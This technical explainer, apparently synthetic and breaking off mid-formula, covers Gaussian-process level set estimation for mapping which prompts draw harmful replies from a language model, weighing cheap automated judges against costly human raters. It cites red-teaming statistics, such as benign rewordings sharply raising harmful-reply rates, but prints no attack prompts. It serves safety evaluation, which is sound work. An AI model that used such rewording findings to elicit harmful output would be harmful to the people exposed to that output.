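# Mapping a model's unsafe prompts with Gaussian-process level set estimation, using cheap automated judges and costly human raters

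## What a map of unsafe prompts is and what it takes to draw one

A map of a language model's unsafe prompts divides a collection of prompts into those that draw harmful replies too often, or replies that are too harmful, and the rest. Safety training leaves gaps, and a developer who knows where they are can train the model against them or filter out the prompts that fall in them. Drawing the map by brute force is expensive because a model gives different replies to the same prompt, so each prompt needs many replies, and a person or a machine has to rate every one for harm. Level set estimation (LSE) is a family of statistical methods designed to need fewer ratings. These methods sort the points of a domain into those where an unknown function exceeds a threshold and those where it doesn't, using the measurements so far to choose where to measure next.

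The unknown harm function f(x) is the expected harm score of a reply sampled from the model for prompt x. A prompt counts as unsafe if f(x) is above a threshold h, and all such prompts form the unsafe region, which mathematicians call a superlevel set. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing generative models, defines the failures it looks for in the same way.

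What f measures depends on how one scores a reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests with a trained classifier that scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 0.75 and estimated the probability of such a reply for each request. Under that yes-or-no scoring, a prompt whose replies all score 0.25 has f = 0. If f is instead the average raw score, that prompt has f = 0.25, the same as a prompt that gets three refusals for every full set of instructions.

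The threshold h must also be chosen, and zero is a poor choice. When Angell and colleagues sampled one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. With h at zero, most of that map would be unsafe, and nobody could tell the remaining safe prompts from ones that fail once in 50,000 tries.

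Most safety evaluations report an average failure rate rather than a map. Suppose 7.5% of a model's replies are harmful. The model may fail 7.5% of the time on every prompt, or every time on 7.5% of the prompts and never on the others. With h = 0.5, there are no unsafe prompts in the first case and several hundred in the second, for a pool of a few thousand. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run. The share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

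Red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its failures, produces a list of prompts that worked. Even a long list may contain only variations on one trick, and it includes no safe prompts. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should chart whole regions of unsafe behaviour instead of reporting a single success rate or collecting isolated failures. A map labels every prompt in the pool as safe or unsafe, including prompts that nobody tested. Any of these labels can be wrong, whereas a list of confirmed failures should contain few errors.

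A map also describes only one model. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares labels on 6,000 prompts with the replies of seven models. Of these prompts, 53% were labeled malicious, but only 509 drew a harmful reply from any of the models. Among those 509 prompts, 159 drew a harmful reply from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. So a label based on a prompt's wording can't replace f, and one model's map is a poor guide to another's.

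### Prompts as points

LSE requires some notion of which prompts are near each other. An embedding provides one by representing each prompt, a string of text, as a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. Broadwater and Broadwater used an OpenAI embedding model that turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers. Munshi and colleagues point out that prompts themselves are discrete, so it makes sense to describe their space as continuous or smooth only after a step such as embedding.

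The embedding turns each prompt into a point, but there are points between prompts that match no text, so they can't be tested on the model. In practice, the domain is therefore a finite pool of prompts, such as a benchmark or a sample of user traffic, and the finished map labels each prompt in the pool. The map will miss any attack style that the pool lacks. The share of the pool labeled unsafe depends at least as much on how the pool was assembled as on the model.

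### The Gaussian process

To label a prompt without rating it many times, we need a model of how f varies across the pool. The usual choice is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions that gives every point a predicted value and an uncertainty. Its prior mean μ(x) is a guess at f before any ratings arrive. Its kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly we expect the values at two points to agree, given how similar the points are. One kernel that Huang and colleagues use is the Matérn, under which the expected agreement fades as the distance between two embeddings grows.

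Suppose that t ratings have come in, and that each equals f at the rated prompt plus an independent Gaussian error with variance σ². The GP's updated mean and variance at any prompt x, rated or not, are then

μₜ(x) = μ(x) + kₜ(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here y is the list of ratings and m is the list of prior guesses for the same prompts, so y − m gives the differences between them. The vector kₜ(x) contains the kernel values between x and each rated prompt, K contains the kernel values among the rated prompts, and I is the identity matrix. A rating above its prior guess raises the prediction at x, and a rating below it lowers the prediction. The effect is stronger when x is closer to the rated prompt and when the rating is less noisy.

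With a single rating, the update reduces to a simple fraction. Suppose the prior mean is 0.2 everywhere, the prior variance is 0.04 and the error variance is 0.01, and a reply to prompt A scores 0.8, which is 0.6 above the prior mean. The prediction at A rises by 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) of that difference, to 0.68, and the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.09. Prompt B is a paraphrase of A, and the kernel value between them is 0.03. Its prediction rises to 0.56, and its standard deviation falls to 0.15. Prompt C is on another subject and has a kernel value of only 0.002 with A, so its prediction rises only to 0.22 and its standard deviation stays at about 0.20.

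Two standard deviations either side of the prediction give A a range of 0.50 to 0.86, so A just about clears a threshold of h = 0.5. B's range is 0.26 to 0.86, which spans the threshold, so B needs more ratings before it can be classified. The LSE algorithm uses these ranges as its confidence bounds.

The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* gives the formulas as exact for additive Gaussian noise. Harm ratings are often yes-or-no or on a five-point scale, so the formulas are only approximate for them, though the approximation improves if each y is an average of several ratings. Another textbook chapter, *Gaussian Process Regression*, describes the method as nearly unbeatable when the relationship is fairly smooth and the signal is strong relative to the noise, and as sometimes good otherwise. For prompts, smoothness means that similar prompts get similar harm scores, and the evidence on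 whether they do is mixed.

Broadwater and Broadwater found some evidence that prompts with similar meanings have similar probabilities of failure. They took the prompts that hadn't failed in any of five replies and ranked them by how many of each prompt's 20 nearest neighbours in the embedding space had already failed. When they sampled more replies to these prompts, the top tenth of the ranking contained 2.31 times as many failing prompts as a random tenth for Qwen, and 1.82 times as many for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B. Their trained classifier did only a little better, at 2.54 and 1.87. They caution that this doesn't establish that the pattern always holds.

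Angell and colleagues found cases where rewording a request greatly changes the chance of a harmful reply. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trickery. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply. For one of the rewordings, the estimate was 19%. That was the highest of the 25, so the typical jump is smaller. With h at 0.1, the two wordings fall on opposite sides of the boundary, and a kernel that treats paraphrases as nearly identical would put one of them on the wrong side. One can choose a kernel that falls off faster with distance, but then each rating informs fewer neighbouring prompts, so the map needs more ratings.

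### Three sources of error

A single rating can miss f(x) because the model happened to give an unusually good or bad reply, because the rater wavered, or because the rater leans one way on prompts like x. In symbols,

y = f(x) + r + e + b(x)

where r is the luck of the reply, e is the rater's noise and b(x) is the rater's bias. Noise averages out when the same rater repeats the rating. Bias stays however often one asks, and it may vary from prompt to prompt.

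*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) illustrates the first term. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full help) across the combinations. The variation came partly from the judge, another language model. Qwen 2.5 gave five byte-identical replies to each of 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed verdicts for nine of those requests.

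Nine in 154, or about 6%, is a low rate. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions, and found that on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. But Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order between trials, so some of these reversals reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. A blunt refusal should be easier to rate consistently than two such similar answers.

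Judges show bias when they consistently disagree in one direction. The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026) reports that scores vary two to four times as much across three judges as across repeated runs of one judge. Larsen had two judges rate the same 35,005 replies. In 1,580 cases, Llama 70B recorded a refusal where Claude 3.5 Haiku recorded partial help, while the reverse happened 197 times. If the judges differed only through random noise of equal size, the two counts would be about equal.

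Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, split scores in much the same way, with a term for the prompt, a term for the reply, a fixed offset for each judge and a residual. Their estimates show that a fixed number of ratings leaves less random variance when spread over several replies than when spent on one. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored from 1 to 10, they estimate a variance of 0.266 between replies and a residual variance of 1.486. Ten ratings of one reply therefore leave a random variance of 0.266 + 1.486/10, or about 0.41, while ten replies with one rating each leave (0.266 + 1.486)/10, or about 0.18. Neither plan changes the judge's offset.

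A fixed offset in a judge's scores does little harm to a map. If a judge scores every prompt 0.1 too high, raising the threshold by 0.1 for that judge gives the same unsafe region. Bias that varies with the prompt is more damaging because it changes the region's shape. For example, a judge might be harsh on rude language and lenient on polite instructions for fraud. Zhu and colleagues include such variation in their residual, but the GP formulas don't account for it. The variance formula above depends on which prompts were rated and on the error variance σ², not on the ratings themselves. A thousand ratings from a consistently mistaken judge therefore narrow the confidence bounds exactly as much as a thousand sound ones would, but around the wrong value.

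When a judge and a human rate the same reply, both scores include the same r, the reply's chance departure from what the model usually does. If the model happened to refuse a request that it usually fulfils, both will score that refusal low, and their agreement adds no evidence about how the model usually behaves. The GP formulas treat the errors of different ratings as independent, so entering two ratings of one reply as separate measurements makes the GP overconfident. Subtracting the judge's score from the human's cancels f(x) and r, leaving only the difference between the two raters' biases and noise. A reply with both scores, called a paired rating, therefore gives direct evidence of the judge's error.

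### Two kinds of rater

Expert ratings are costly and slow, while a language model acting as a judge rates quickly and cheaply (Kim, 2026, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*). Kim takes human ratings as the standard by assumption, as does most work on judges. Human ratings then have zero bias by definition, and a judge's bias is its systematic difference from them. Human ratings are still noisy, however. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants and measured only moderate agreement among them (Krippendorff's α was 0.43 in the main round, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Because of this noise, a map based on human ratings needs more than one rater on the hard cases.

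In the same study, crowdworkers rated 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 did the same task on about 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each, so a human label cost nearly eighty times as much. At those rates, rating all 854,100 replies in Broadwater and Broadwater's deep run on Qwen would cost about $850 with a judge and about $71,000 with people.

Both prices are probably low for rating a model's replies, because TikTok comments are short. The median in this collection is 14 words, and the paid hours in the main round work out at roughly ten seconds per reading. At the same wage and platform fee, a reply that takes a minute to read would cost about 27 cents. Unreliable workers raise the cost further. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33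 per 100 usable ones. Specialists cost far more, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for oncologists. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) assumes $5 for a human judgment and a cent or less for a model's, a ratio of at least 500 to 1.

Because the judge is so much cheaper than human raters, a natural plan is to have it rate nearly every prompt and to use people only where the map is uncertain. This plan depends on whether LSE with confidence bounds can map a pool of prompts where harm may jump from one paraphrase to the next. It also depends on whether a single map can combine ratings from the judge and from people, since the judge's errors include a bias that can't be detected by collecting more of its ratings.

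## The confidence-bound algorithm, tested on lake measurements

The standard methods for level set estimation with a Gaussian process come from two conference papers unrelated to language models. The 2005 paper searched for the cosmological parameters that fit the observed sky, and the 2013 paper mapped algae in a lake. Both deal with a large set of candidate points, measurements that take a lot of time or money, and a threshold h, as does mapping unsafe prompts.

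### The straddle rule

Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, compared several rules for choosing the next measurement. Measuring where the GP gives the closest to even odds that f exceeds h neglects parts of the boundary. A point whose true value is almost exactly h stays near even odds however many times one measures it, so the rule keeps selecting points on one stretch. Measuring where the standard deviation is largest covers the whole domain, including places so far from the threshold that a precise value is useless.

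The straddle rule mixes the two ideas. It gives each candidate the score

1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|

and picks the highest. A point scores well if its prediction is both uncertain and close to the threshold. A negative score means that the 95% interval around the prediction lies entirely on one side of h.

Bryan and colleagues counted the measurements each rule needed to put 99% of test points on the correct side of the threshold. On a smooth function of two variables, straddle needed 106, the largest-deviation rule 207 and random choice 617. The even-odds rule had not reached 99% after 10,000. With four variables and a target of 95%, straddle needed 1,265, the largest-deviation rule 2,320 and random choice 6,254. Other rules that combined the same two quantities did about as well as straddle. One of them, the probability of misclassification times the standard deviation, needed 740 measurements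 on a function with a jump, compared with 963 for straddle. So the exact formula seems to matter less than using both quantities.

In their main application, they looked for every combination of seven cosmological parameters compatible with measurements of the cosmic microwave background. Each combination took about three minutes to simulate. An earlier grid of 5.6 million combinations had missed one of three compatible regions entirely. Straddle used about a tenth as many simulations overall and put 5,488 points in that region. This worked because the candidates were drawn at random from the whole parameter space. A fixed pool of prompts is more like the grid, in that it can miss a region entirely.

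### The 2013 algorithm, step by step

Straddle only chooses which points to measure. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, added a way to label points, a stopping rule and a guarantee. Their algorithm starts with a finite pool of points, a GP prior, a threshold h and an accuracy ε, the error tolerated around the threshold. All points begin in an undecided set. Each round goes as follows.

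1. For every undecided point, compute the interval μ(x) ± √β σ(x), where the multiplier √β sets how cautious the bounds are.
2. Intersect this interval with all the earlier ones for the same point. The result runs from a lower bound l(x) to an upper bound u(x), and it can only shrink from round to round.
3. Move x to the high set if l(x) + ε > h, and to the low set if u(x) − ε ≤ h.
4. Give each point still undecided the ambiguity score min(u(x) − h, h − l(x)), and measure the point with the highest score.
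5. Update the GP with the new reading. Stop when the undecided set is empty.

The ambiguity score is how far the interval extends past the threshold on its shorter side. Without the intersection in step 2, the score equals √β σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|, which is the straddle score with a different multiplier.

Once the algorithm has put a point in the high or low set, it never re-examines that point, even if later readings nearby suggest that the label was wrong.

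### One reading, worked through

Suppose the points lie on a line. The prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1, and the kernel is the squared exponential with length 1, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The threshold is 0.5, the noise variance is 0.1, the multiplier is 3 and ε is 0. The first measurement, at x = 0, gives a reading of 2. The GP formulas then give these values at four points:

| x | Prediction | Lower bound | Upper bound | Status | Ambiguity |
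|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 2.72 | unsafe | – |
| 1 | 1.10 | −1.34 | 3.55 | undecided | 1.84 |
| 1.6 | 0.51 | −2.39 | 3.40 | undecided | 2.89 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −2.98 | 3.02 | undecided | 2.52 |

At x = 0, the whole interval is above 0.5, so one reading is enough to label the point. At x = 1, the reading raises the prediction well above the threshold but leaves the interval wide, so the point remains undecided. It scores lower than x = 3, about which the reading gives almost no information, so the algorithm measures x = 3 next. If x = 1.6 is also in the pool, it scores higher than x = 3 because its prediction is right at the threshold.

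The table uses the plain intervals. Before any reading, every point had an interval from −3 to 3, and intersecting the plain intervals with this one caps their upper bounds at 3. With that cap, the scores at x = 1.6 and x = 3 both fall to 2.50, while the score at x = 1 doesn't change.

The same reading also lets the algorithm label points that nobody measured. Every point within about 0.3 of x = 0 has a lower bound above 0.5, so the algorithm moves it to the high set at once. This saves measurements, but the labels can be wrong if the kernel is wrong.

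### The lake and the servers

For the lake test, Gotovos and colleagues started with 2,024 chlorophyll readings that an autonomous boat had taken in a vertical slice of Lake Zurich. They fitted a GP to the readings, drew a surface from it on a 100 × 100 grid and treated those 10,000 values as the truth. They set the threshold h at 1.3 fluorescence units. In a second test, they pinged 1,768 servers around the world and mapped where the round trip took more than 200 milliseconds. They used 200 servers to fit the kernel and the other 1,568 for the test. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of points labeled high that are actually high with the share of actually high points that the algorithm finds.

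The algorithm and the straddle rule performed about equally well on both datasets, as one would expect from their formulas, and both clearly beat the largest-deviation rule. The 2013 algorithm's advantages over straddle are therefore its labels and its guarantee, not its choice of measurements. The lake is an easy test because a GP generated the surface, so a GP is the right model for it. The server latencies are real, but they vary over only two dimensions, latitude and longitude.

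Gotovos and colleagues also chose measurements in batches of 30, which is how one would probably buy ratings from crowdworkers. Taking the 30 highest-scoring points works badly because they cluster together and give nearly the same information. For prompts, that would mean paying people to rate 30 paraphrases of one request. The GP's variance doesn't depend on the measured values, so one can update the standard deviations after each pick and leave the predictions unchanged until the readings arrive. With this correction, batching reduces accuracy only slightly. To reach an F1 score of 0.95, the boat had to travel more than six times as far when sampling one point at a time as it did with batches.

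In another variant, the threshold h is a fraction of the function's unknown maximum. This would suit a developer who wants to find the worst prompts but can't say what score is unacceptable. This variant took notably more measurements because the algorithm must also locate the maximum. A simple adaptation of straddle settled on a wrong estimate of the maximum and never corrected it.

### The guarantee

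The guarantee limits how many measurements the algorithm needs. It requires a multiplier that grows with the number of steps t:

βₜ = 2 log(|D| π² t² / 6δ)

Here |D| is the number of points in the pool and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With the function scaled so that the prior variance is at most 1, and with noise variance σ², the algorithm stops after at most T measurements, where T is the smallest whole number for which

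T / (β_T γ_T) ≥ 2 / (ε² log(1 + 1/σ²))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every mislabeled point then has a true value within ε of the threshold. If h is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, a prompt with f = 0.48 may be labeled unsafe, but a prompt with f = 0.40 should not be.

γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that any T measurements could reduce uncertainty about the whole function. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the first reading gains ½ log(1 + 1/0.1), or about 1.20 units of information. A second reading at the same point adds only 0.32, while one at an unrelated point adds another 1.20. If the values at neighbouring points are closely related, a few readings provide most of the available information, and γ_T then grows more slowly than T. If every point is independent of the others, γ_T grows as fast as T until every point in the pool has a reading.

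The proof assumes that f is a random draw from a GP whose kernel is known. In the experiments, Gotovos and colleagues fitted the kernel to separate data from the 200 spare servers and a second set of lake readings. Someone mapping prompts would need earlier ratings to do the same. If the fitted kernel is too smooth, the intervals are too narrow, and the algorithm assigns final labels based on them. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) propose choosing the measurement expected to most enlarge the region identified as above the threshold, with an added variance term for robustness. Their guarantee on exploration holds even when the prior is wrong, but it is asymptotic, so it doesn't cover a fixed budget.

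The proof also assumes independent Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a known variance. Ratings from a biased judge average f(x) + b(x), where b(x) is the judge's bias on prompt x, so at best the algorithm maps where the judge's average score exceeds h. A mislabeled prompt can then be as far as ε + |b(x)| from the threshold. Independence fails when two raters score the same reply. The variance also changes from prompt to prompt. For yes-or-no ratings it is f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at f = 0.5 and close to zero for prompts that the model nearly always refuses. Researchers have since extended level set estimation to yes-or-no readings and to noise that varies between inputs, and *Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, allows a choice between noise levels at different costs.

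### A smaller multiplier

With δ = 0.05 and a pool of 5,694 prompts, the size of Broadwater and Broadwater's, the theorem's multiplier starts at 4.9 and reaches 7.2 by the thousandth rating. Gotovos and colleagues considered it fairly conservative and used a constant 3 in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't apply to those results. When a prompt's neighbours give no information about it, shrinking its interval to a given width takes almost six times as many ratings with a multiplier of 7.2 as with a multiplier of 3.

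*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2024) shows how to keep a guarantee with a much smaller multiplier. At each step, the algorithm draws β at random from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and uses √β as the multiplier in the straddle score. The multiplier averages 1.25 and does not depend on the size of the pool or the number of steps. It is below 1 in about 39% of draws, which favours points next to the presumed boundary, and above 3 in about 1%, which favours unexplored areas.

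They also drop the undecided set and label each point by the side of the threshold on which its prediction falls. For a mislabeled point, the loss is its distance from the threshold, |f(x) − h|, and for a correct label it is zero. After t steps, the expected loss, averaged over the pool, is at most

√(4γₜ / (t log(1 + 1/σ²)))

This bounds an average, whereas the 2013 theorem covers every point. That weakening matters for a safety map because, in a pool of 5,694 prompts, 57 that are each wrong by 0.5 together add only 0.005 to the average loss. Inatsu and colleagues can also bound the loss with high probability, but they acknowledge this bound is loose.

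In their tests, the randomized rule did as well as the older ones or better on three synthetic functions with 2,500 points each and on a 6,586-point map of defects in a silicon ingot. They concede that the improvement over a fixed multiplier isn't dramatic. The practical benefit is that nobody has to choose the multiplier.

### When to stop

If ε is zero, the 2013 stopping rule may never take effect, because a point whose value equals h can't be classified as above or below it. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule without any allowance for error on three noisy test functions and two silicon ingots. The rule often failed to stop the search before the budget ran out.

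A third label covers points within a margin around the threshold h. For each point, the GP gives the probabilities that the value is above the margin, below it or inside it, and the point gets the most probable of the three labels. The remaining probability, r(x), is the chance that this label is wrong. The algorithm measures the point with the largest r(x) and stops when the sum of r(x) over the whole pool falls to 0.01. The chance that at least one label is wrong can't exceed this sum, so the whole map has at least a 99% chance of being correct, provided that the GP is a good model.

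This standard is demanding because, in a pool of 5,694 prompts, the average chance of error per prompt has to fall to about one in 570,000. Ishibashi and colleagues describe the method as conservative. A wide margin makes it feasible. They set the margin through a number L, roughly the minimum number of readings for a point that remains too close to call, and used L = 5. With a prior variance of 0.04 and an error variance of 0.01, as in the earlier example with prompts A, B and C, their formula gives a margin of 0.21 on each side of h for this pool. If h = 0.5, any prompt between 0.29 and 0.71 could correctly receive the middle label. Raising L to 50 narrows the margin to 0.07.

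The finished map is more useful when fewer points have the middle label. If H points have the high label and U have the middle one, the F1 score is at least 2H/(2H + U), with the same 99% probability. For 400 prompts labelled unsafe and 100 undetermined, this lower bound is 0.89.

In the experiments, the rule stopped the search at about the time accuracy levelled off. But the same experiments cast some doubt on the earlier comparisons, because none of the selection rules, including straddle and the new one, clearly beat measuring wherever the standard deviation was largest. The reason isn't obvious. Ishibashi and colleagues re-estimated the kernel as readings came in, whereas Gotovos and colleagues had fixed theirs beforehand, and each comparison used only five random starts. For someone with a rating budget, knowing when to stop may be more useful than a better rule for choosing prompts.

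### From two dimensions to a thousand

The 2013 algorithm works on a finite pool, so it needs a grid to handle a continuous domain. According to Shekhar and Javidi (2019), in *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation*, the grid has to grow as t²ᴰ with the number of steps t and the dimension D for the theory to hold. In ten dimensions, that is on the order of 10⁴⁰ points by the hundredth step. Their algorithm instead divides the domain into cells and measures at the centre of a cell. It splits a cell once the remaining uncertainty at the centre is smaller than the amount f could vary across the cell. Cells far from the threshold stay large, and the computation needed for a simplified version grows only linearly with the dimension.

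*Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the grid by searching the whole space for the point with the largest value of σ(x)/max(ε, |μ(x) − h|). This is the even-odds rule, modified so that the method doesn't keep measuring points very close to the threshold forever. After enough measurements, any given point still unclassified is within 2ε of the threshold, with a probability that the user sets. In six tests with two to six variables, the method beat four others, including straddle and the 2013 algorithm.

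Its lead was largest on two functions whose high region was scattered islands that covered less than 8% of the domain. The older rules tended to stay at the first boundary they found. The unsafe prompts of a safety-trained model may well be scattered in this way, with a handful of unrelated weaknesses among many safe prompts. The test closest to AI safety mapped how far one can scale, rotate and shear images of digits before a small image classifier makes too many errors. In that test, the high region was one connected range, and the lead was smaller.

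A fixed pool of prompts needs no grid, so the repairs for continuous domains matter mainly if new prompts can be written during the search. High dimension weakens the guarantee in either case. For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, the condition on T becomes

T / (log T)ᵈ⁺² ≥ C/ε²

where C is a constant. In two dimensions, the left side starts to grow with T once T exceeds about 55. The embeddings that Broadwater and Broadwater used have 1,024 numbers, and there the left side starts to grow only when T exceeds e¹⁰²⁶, a number with 446 digits. As a limit on the number of ratings, this is worthless.

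For a finite pool, γ_T has another limit that doesn't depend on dimension, because one can't learn more than the value of every point. But this limit helps little if the kernel treats most prompts as nearly unrelated. Each newly rated prompt then adds the same amount of information, and the theorem's condition can't hold until the algorithm has rated the prompts repeatedly. The guarantee remains true, but it no longer implies any saving over rating the whole pool.

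In Shekhar and Javidi's analysis, the error depends on the dimension of the region where f is close to the threshold, which can be smaller than the dimension of the whole space. For a smooth kernel, and ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes 16 times as many measurements if that region has two dimensions, and 4,096 times as many if it has ten. Embeddings of real prompts may occupy a surface with far fewer than 1,024 dimensions, in which case counting all 1,024 is too pessimistic. Even five dimensions can be difficult, though. On two of three five-variable functions that Inatsu and colleagues tried, random choice led by at least one measure of accuracy for roughly the first half of the 500 steps. None of these papers tests the methods on text, but later systems such as ProEval do.

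### Functions with jumps

Suppose that f stays near 0.05 as someone gradually rewords a request, then jumps to 0.9 at a particular wording. No prompt has f = 0.5, but the boundary of the unsafe region is still clear. A GP with a smooth kernel fits a gradual rise instead of a jump, and it puts the boundary wherever that rise crosses h.

This can go wrong in the one-reading example. After the reading at x = 0, the algorithm gave every point within 0.3 a final label of unsafe. If f drops below the threshold at x = 0.2, every point between 0.2 and 0.3 has the wrong label, and the algorithm will never measure those points to correct it.

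Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, tested straddle on simulated physical and biological systems with abrupt changes. In one, a ball rolls over terrain with two dips, and its launch speed, the friction and the bounce of the walls determine which dip it stops in. With a budget of 250 simulations, straddle did well at first but never reached an F1 score of 0.97, whatever the starting points. On a genetic switch with four parameters, it never reached 0.95 with the same budget. These results fit with those of Bryan and colleagues. Their straddle rule reached 99% accuracy on a two-dimensional function with a jump, but it needed 963 measurements, about nine times as many as on the smooth function.

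As a remedy, Betti and colleagues propose estimating the boundary directly instead of estimating f. They label each measured point as above or below the threshold and fit the boundary with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by as wide a gap as possible. They then spread new measurements along the estimated boundary. On the problems with jumps, this was more accurate than straddle within the same budget.

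Their method treats measurements as free of noise, so one measurement is enough to tell which side of the threshold a point is on. One rated reply isn't enough to tell this for a prompt. If f = 0.6 and h = 0.5, it takes nearly 100 yes-or-no ratings before the observed rate is typically two standard errors above the threshold. If f = 0.95, the majority of three ratings is right more than 99% of the time. Classification is therefore most attractive if the model does switch abruptly from almost always refusing to almost never refusing, because each label then needs only a few ratings.

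The jump to 19% that Angell and colleagues found in Phi-4 is not so convenient, because with the threshold h at 0.1, it would take about 75 ratings to place the riskier wording two standard errors above it. The classifier also refines only the parts of the boundary that the initial sample revealed. Betti and colleagues see no general reason why it would find a separate region, so an unsafe cluster that the first few dozen prompts miss could remain unmapped.

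## Truncated variance reduction: choosing between cheap noisy and costly clean measurements

The straddle rule and the 2013 algorithm choose which prompt to measure, but they treat all measurements as equally expensive and equally noisy. A developer with both an automated judge and human raters also has to decide which should rate the reply. Truncated variance reduction (TruVaR), which Bogunovic and colleagues published in 2016, makes both decisions together. It calculates how much uncertainty each combination of prompt and measurement type would remove per unit of cost, and picks the combination with the highest value.

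### How the algorithm works

Like the 2013 algorithm, TruVaR keeps a set M of undecided points, and a point leaves M once its confidence bounds lie entirely above or below the threshold h. The search runs in epochs, each with a target η for the half-width of the bounds, √β σ(x). When every point in M has reached the target, the algorithm multiplies η by a factor below 1 and starts the next epoch. In the experiments, η started at 1 and fell to a tenth of its previous value after each epoch.

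Within an epoch, each candidate measurement x gets the score

[ Σ max(β σ²(z), η²) − Σ max(β σ²(z | x), η²) ] / c(x)

Both sums run over the undecided points z. Here σ(z) is the current standard deviation at z, σ(z | x) is what it would be after measuring x, and c(x) is the cost. The difference between the sums is the uncertainty that measuring x would remove from all the undecided points, including x's neighbours. Straddle uses only the uncertainty at x itself.

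The max truncates the variance, so once the bounds at a point are as narrow as the target, narrowing them further adds nothing to the score. The algorithm therefore focuses on points whose bounds are still wider than the target. Dividing by the cost c(x) then favours cheap measurements.

Suppose that prompts A, B and C from the earlier example are all undecided, each with a variance of 0.04. B is a paraphrase of A, and C is on another subject. With β = 4 and η = 0.2, the target corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1. Each prompt adds 0.16 to the first sum, for a total of 0.48. Rating A with a noise variance of 0.01 would cut A's term to 0.032, which the truncation raises to 0.04. It would also cut B's term to 0.088 and barely change C's, so the total would fall by 0.19. Rating C would reduce only C's term, and the total would fall by 0.12. If both ratings cost the same, A has the higher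 score. If C's replies are so short that they cost half as much to rate, C's score doubles to 0.24, which is higher than A's.

The readings so far affect the score only by determining which points are in M. All undecided points count equally, so a prompt whose bounds barely touch h gets as much weight as one whose prediction is exactly h. As with the 2013 algorithm, one can choose a whole batch in advance. Another variant lets points return to M if later readings cast doubt on their labels. Bogunovic and colleagues used this variant in an optimization experiment where they re-estimated the kernel during the search, and it would suit prompts for the same reason.

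### The lake again, with a fuel bill

Bogunovic and colleagues first tested TruVaR on the chlorophyll readings from Lake Zurich, this time on a 50 × 50 grid with h = 1.5 and no noise. When every measurement cost the same, TruVaR did about as well as straddle and the 2013 algorithm.

They then set the cost at 0.25 per unit of horizontal travel and 4 per unit of depth, plus a fixed 4 per measurement. TruVaR reached a higher F1 score than the 2013 algorithm at a much lower cost. It tended to move the boat short distances and often took several readings at different depths without moving it. Because the 2013 algorithm ignores costs, this result shows that accounting for them helps, but not that TruVaR does so especially well.

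The experiment most like choosing between raters used a random function drawn from a GP with variance 1, on another 50 × 50 grid. The threshold was 2.25, which only about 1% of points exceed in an average draw. For each reading, TruVaR could choose a noise variance of 0.05 at a cost of 2, 0.001 at a cost of 10, or 0.000001 at a cost of 15. Bogunovic and colleagues also ran the 2013 algorithm separately at each noise level. Its noisiest version did well early on and its cleanest did better later, but TruVaR beat all three throughout.

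TruVaR started with noisy readings and gradually moved to cleaner ones. By the end, it had spent about the same amount on each noise level, which at these prices means that about 75% of the readings were of the noisiest kind and 10% of the cleanest.

### The price of precision

This switch follows from the formula for the GP's variance. Suppose that the variance at x is currently v, and that a reading there has noise variance n and costs c. The reading lowers the variance at any point z by

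Cov(z, x)² / (v + n)

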